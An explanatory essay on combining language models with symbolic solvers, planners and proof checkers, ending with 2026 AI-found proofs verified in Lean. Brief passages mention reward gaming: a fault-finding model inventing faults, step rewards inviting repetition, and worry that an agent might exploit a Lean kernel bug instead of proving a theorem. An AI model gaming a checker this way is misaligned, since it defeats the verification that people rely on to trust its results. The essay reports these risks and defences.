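The choice of solver sometimes depends on a few words in the question. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports a system based on Llama 3.3 70B that chose the intended solver 86% of the time overall but only 53% on ProntoQA, a set of simple deductions. The system often confused a solver that treats statements it cannot derive as false with one that treats them as unknown. The phrase "true or false" in a question fits the first solver, while "true, false or unknown" signals the second.

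### Planning for robots

Robot designers face a similar choice between one network that does everything and a network combined with a symbolic program. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a simulated version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. Marcus cites this comparison in favour of hybrid systems. The purely neural model, π0, turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. In the hybrid, a classical planner works out the sequence of moves from a formal description of what each action requires and changes, and small networks locate the blocks and carry out each move.

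The hybrid did far better than π0 with three blocks and was the only one to succeed with four. It had learned from only 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and no complete solutions, while π0 had learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the hybrid took 34 minutes to train, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used about 1% of the energy.

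The experiment is good evidence for this particular hybrid design, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of symbolic reasoning. One version of π0 received correct, optimal plans from outside and only had to carry them out. It still failed with four blocks, so its problem there was moving the blocks, not working out the order. The hybrid also had its own object detector, and people had labelled the steps in its demonstrations.

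*SkipVLA* (2026) comes closer to doing so, because it adds classical planning to two existing neural models and compares each with and without it. On three pick-and-place tasks with real robots, planning improved success rates and speed, and cut energy use per successful attempt by an average of 29% for one model and 52% for the other.

A planner needs a formal description of the scene, which comes from perception instead of translation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that processes images and text explores its surroundings to build this description, and the planner allows only actions whose conditions are met. If the model mistakes a red block for a blue one, the planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong arrangement of blocks.

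## Checking the model's work with a verifier

A solver works out the answer itself, whereas a *verifier* only accepts or rejects what a model proposes. The model can guess, follow an analogy or make false starts, because the verifier examines only the final proof or plan.

### Why checking can be easier than deriving

Suppose a reasoner needs a 20-step proof and has ten plausible moves at every step. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of moves, but checking a finished proof takes only 20 steps. A filled Sudoku grid is also much easier to check than to produce. For problems in the class NP, such as Boolean satisfiability, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, some of these problems have no polynomial-time method for finding a solution.

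This advantage depends on having something short to check. One counterexample is enough to show that an argument about 50 true-or-false statements is invalid. Showing that it is valid may require an extremely long proof, which also takes a long time to check.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. The proof assistant Lean relies on a small program, its *kernel*, to check every step of a proof. Its developers intend the kernel to be sound, but it is far from complete as a judge of ordinary mathematics, because it can't check a proof written in English, even a correct one. It needs a formal proof, which Hales (2026) defines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs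 have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

### How a checker's errors affect the result

Suppose a model's attempts at a theorem are right with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A model that is right only 2% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, of producing at least one correct proof in 200 independent attempts. A sound and complete checker will accept the correct proofs and reject the incorrect ones.

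Now suppose the checker accepts a share $c$ of correct proofs and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.02$, $c = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, this comes to 67%. On average, 200 attempts contain four correct proofs, and the checker accepts those four along with two incorrect ones. The same checker does much worse on harder problems:

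| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts for a 98% chance of success | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 96% |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 20,000 | 4 | 200 | 2% |

A checker that seems good enough on easy problems can be nearly useless on the hard ones, where people most want help. If a statement is false, every proof of it is wrong, so a checker that accepts 1% of wrong proofs will accept at least one of 200 attempts 87% of the time.

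Incompleteness in a checker does less damage than unsoundness. A sound checker that rejects half of all correct proofs still accepts no incorrect ones, and the model can make up for the lost proofs by making 400 attempts instead of 200. More attempts don't help with an unsound checker, because the incorrect proofs it accepts increase in proportion to the correct ones.

Adding a second checker, also with a 1% error rate, would raise the share of correct proofs in the 2% case from 67% to 99.5% if the two checkers make mistakes independently. Having the same model check twice would probably help much less, since it may miss the same error both times.

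The 98% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent and the model can sometimes solve the problem. A model could average 2% on a benchmark by solving 4% of the problems half the time and never solving the rest. Even with a perfect checker, 200 attempts per problem would solve only that 4%.

### A loop of proposals and criticism

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed a design called *LLM-Modulo*. They argued that language models can't plan or verify plans reliably on their own, but are good sources of ideas for other programs to test. The system works in a loop:

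1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Several critics examine it. Some are exact programs that check, for example, whether every action is possible when the plan calls for it. Others judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
3. If a critic objects, the software adds the objection to the prompt and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when the critics accept it.

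GPT-4 produced correct plans for block-stacking problems about a third of the time on its own, and 82% of the time with an exact plan checker and up to 15 rounds. When the researchers replaced the action and object names with unrelated words, GPT-4 reached only about 10% with the checker. The logic was the same and the checker worked just as well, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a correct plan for it to accept.

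In a related experiment, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 criticize its own answers to planning, graph-colouring and arithmetic puzzles. Its performance became much worse, but it improved greatly when an exact checker judged the answers instead. Most of the improvement remained when the checker gave no explanation and the model just tried again. In these tests, at least, the benefit came mainly from filtering out wrong answers, as in the arithmetic above, and much less from the model learning from criticism. GPT-4 is now old, and later models are far better critics.

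### Searching for proofs with a symbolic partner

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, gives its symbolic program a larger role than checking. A deduction engine derives everything it can from the facts about a diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then prove that the two halves of the triangle are congruent, so the angles are equal.

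The symbolic engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by itself and 25 when the language model suggested points to add to the diagrams. The model never has to make a valid inference, because a useless suggestion only wastes time. It learned from 100 million examples that a symbolic program had generated, so the system depends on symbolic methods in training as well.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and is not limited to geometry. A network proposes a step, and Lean applies it if it is valid and returns what is left to prove. A search program explores many sequences of steps. Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data, which makes the network better at choosing steps.

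At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. Both systems are clearly neurosymbolic, since a symbolic program takes part in the search for every proof.

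### Checkers that are themselves networks

A language model can also learn to judge solutions written in ordinary language. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a verifier on school word problems. The system generated many solutions to each problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly. Extra attempts can't lower accuracy in this way with a sound checker, because it never accepts a wrong solution.

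Training a verifier to judge individual steps helps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 human judgments on steps in solutions to competition problems. A verifier trained on these judgments picked a right answer for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 70% for a majority vote.

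A more recent system, DeepSeekMath-V2 from November 2025, trains one model to find faults in written proofs and uses its verdicts to train another to write them. A further check tests whether the reported faults are real, since the first model could otherwise score well by inventing faults. Learned checkers like these can evaluate arguments that Lean can't, but they don't guarantee that a proof is correct.

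### Using a verifier only in training

A verifier can also be used only during training. Rewarding only correct answers can reinforce invalid reasoning, but a model rewarded only for valid steps can learn to repeat itself, since restating a fact is always valid. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with a method called SPRING. The model writes each step in English and as a formula, and the solver Z3 classifies the formula.

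Suppose pumps A, B and C are in bays 1, 2 and 3, one pump to a bay. The clues are that A is not in bay 1 and that B is in bay 3. The solver would classify the following steps, taken in order, like this:

| Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A is in bay 2 | Valid and novel | It follows from the clues, and no earlier step implies it |
| A is not in bay 3 | Valid but not novel | The previous step already implies it |
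| B is in bay 3 | Valid but not novel | It repeats a clue |
| C is in bay 1, 2 or 3 | Tautological | It is true whatever the clues are |
| C is in bay 2 | Contradictory | It conflicts with the clues |

A step is valid if the premises are consistent with it and inconsistent with its negation. It is novel if the earlier steps and the puzzle's general rules leave both the step and its negation possible. Training rewards novel steps and steps that agree with the final answer, and penalizes contradictory steps.

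Ali and colleagues tested four language models. On ZebraLogic puzzles, SPRING raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points over the original models and up to 15 points over the best method that rewarded only final answers. On AR-LSAT exam questions, the largest gains were 64 and 11 points, respectively. The smaller gains better measure the effect of step-by-step rewards, because training on answers alone already produces much of the improvement.

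The solver's results depend on the model's translation of the clues. The software checks that the translated clues lead to exactly one answer, but a mistranslation can pass that test, as in Draft-and-Prune. And because the solver is used only during training, the finished model can still take an invalid step. Still, SPRING improved deduction without changing the network's architecture, which is evidence against the claim that training can't make up for what the network lacks, although it needed a symbolic program to provide the rewards.

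### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025, one year after AlphaProof, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both received the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither model used a proof assistant. The olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

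These proofs are a few pages long at most, and five correct solutions are a small sample, but they show that a model can produce original, rigorous arguments without a symbolic system. Both companies attributed their results to reinforcement learning and more computation per problem, and Google also said its model explored several lines of thought in parallel.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model family its system belonged to at the time, describes the models as mixture-of-experts transformers. DeepSeekMath-V2 gives clearer evidence about architecture because DeepSeek has published both the design and the weights. It is also a mixture-of-experts transformer, with no recurrent memory or logical units. It too solved five of the six 2025 problems, using its learned checker and a lot of computation, so Olympiad mathematics doesn't require new layers.

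### The proofs of autumn 2026

A year later, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down, developing a singularity in finite time under the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a piece of the same title, a group of AI agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started. After this discovery, it took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and check it, using GPT-6 Astra.

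On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an "internal frontier model" produced them, using on average as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

One of the results was a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper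 was impossible to read without help from AI.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 problems were among about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI therefore needed a way to separate good attempts from bad ones. If every attempt had ended in a claimed proof, a checker with a 1% error rate would have let through about one wrong result for every ten right ones. OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs by October 10, so its selection was probably much stricter.

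None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalizing mathematics. One would expect this if Lean catches errors that lead to withdrawals, but it is weak evidence because more than half of all the papers had no Lean code and a sign error caused all three withdrawals.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), it appeared as a four-page note and Lean code, without a paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and also proves the generalized hypothesis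 for a family of related functions.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Nobody could read that much code in a day, but Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review. The certification rests on four points:

1. **The formal statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal more than a year earlier. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
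2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also searched the code for hidden assumptions. This matters because a single added axiom could assert the conclusion. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results they rely on. Nanoda took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof on the machine used by Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

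Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which most of mathematics also depends on. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof.

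Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it.

Mathematicians were slower to understand the proof. By November 22, Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long, but it still reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 unproved statements and relied on the Lean code for the rest. For the time being, mathematicians' confidence in the theorem depended almost entirely on the checkers.

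### Whether the models reason or the checker does

These results can be read as showing that learned models can now carry out very long chains of valid reasoning. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts on formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". Aaronson makes fun of the opposite view in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title uses a 2021 term for language models that supposedly only recombine text without understanding it.

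The number of attempts supports this reading. A verifier can only accept a proof that the model writes, so the model must have a reasonable chance of finding one. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result used between 1 and 20 million tokens. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, that allows between 10 and 200 attempts. Blind guessing would not find a long proof in 200 attempts, or in any number that a computer could run.

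Those who favour the other reading point out that the guarantee comes from a symbolic program, which makes the whole system neurosymbolic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example, because without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust 17 million lines that nobody had read. Claude almost certainly also ran Lean while writing the proof and corrected what Lean rejected. Even with only one error per million lines, a first draft would have contained about 17 errors and failed to compile, and the best model in the ProofGrid tests made nearly one error per 100 lines.

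So the length of this proof is not evidence that a model can write millions of valid lines unaided. The Navier–Stokes proof and the olympiad results are better evidence about models working alone, because their formal checking came afterwards or not at all. These are the main cases side by side:

| Result | What took part in finding the proof | What checked the finished proof |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Language model and deduction engine | Deduction engine |
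| AlphaProof, 2024 | Network, search program and Lean | Lean |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Language models writing in English | People |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | AI agents, before formalization | Lean |
| Unique Games, October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude, almost certainly with Lean | Lean and independent checkers |

Less is public about the Unique Games proof. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions Lean as a way to check proofs but doesn't say whether the model also used it to find them.

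Whether all these systems count as neurosymbolic depends on the definition. Mättas and colleagues require symbols to play a direct part in learning or inference. AlphaProof meets that requirement, and so does Claude if it ran Lean while writing. The olympiad models of 2025 don't meet it, and a model whose proof someone else formalizes later probably doesn't either. Belle and Marcus use a looser definition and acknowledge in a footnote that people debate whether a code interpreter counts in the same way as a solver.

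A mathematician who checks a proof in Lean gains a guarantee, but needing that check doesn't imply that the mathematician's brain lacks the structure for logic. Similarly, a network that reasons well may still need a checker to make its proofs certain, so that need is not a reason to change the network's layers.

The first reading doesn't show that an ordinary transformer is enough, either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about the architecture of their strongest models, which might use looped or recurrent layers. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't describe its model's design at all. The published evidence for ordinary transformers covers problems only up to olympiad level, which are much easier than the conjectures of 2026.

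### A correct proof of the wrong statement

As with a solver, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's post gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses a type of number that includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

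People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, an engineer might want to prove that every safe plant shuts down in time, but define "safe" in a way that no plant can satisfy. The theorem is then true because no plant counts as safe, and a checker will correctly accept a one-line proof.

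The statement can be hard to read when its terms are not yet in Mathlib. Xena's post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has formalized a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups.

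The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds. If the list had left out a group, for example, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But the proof would still succeed if a mistake made the theorem weaker, such as a definition of "simple" that excludes too many groups.

People also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. Of OpenAI's 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the code proves the conjecture.

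### Reasoning that has no formal checker

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because its statements can be exact and its axioms are few. Some other fields have partial checkers, which can test whether a timetable has clashes, whether a robot's plan is possible in its model of the world, or whether software passes a set of tests. Tests are an unsound verifier unless they cover every case, because incorrect software can still pass them.

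Most everyday reasoning has no such checker. In the plant example, Lean could confirm the inference, but not whether the technician looked at the right pump or someone has cut the alarm's wire. A doctor's diagnosis or a lawyer's argument depends even more on uncertain or unstated premises, and on words whose meaning people dispute.

The available checkers for such questions are people and other language models. Both sometimes accept bad arguments, so their approval is least reliable on questions the model rarely gets right.
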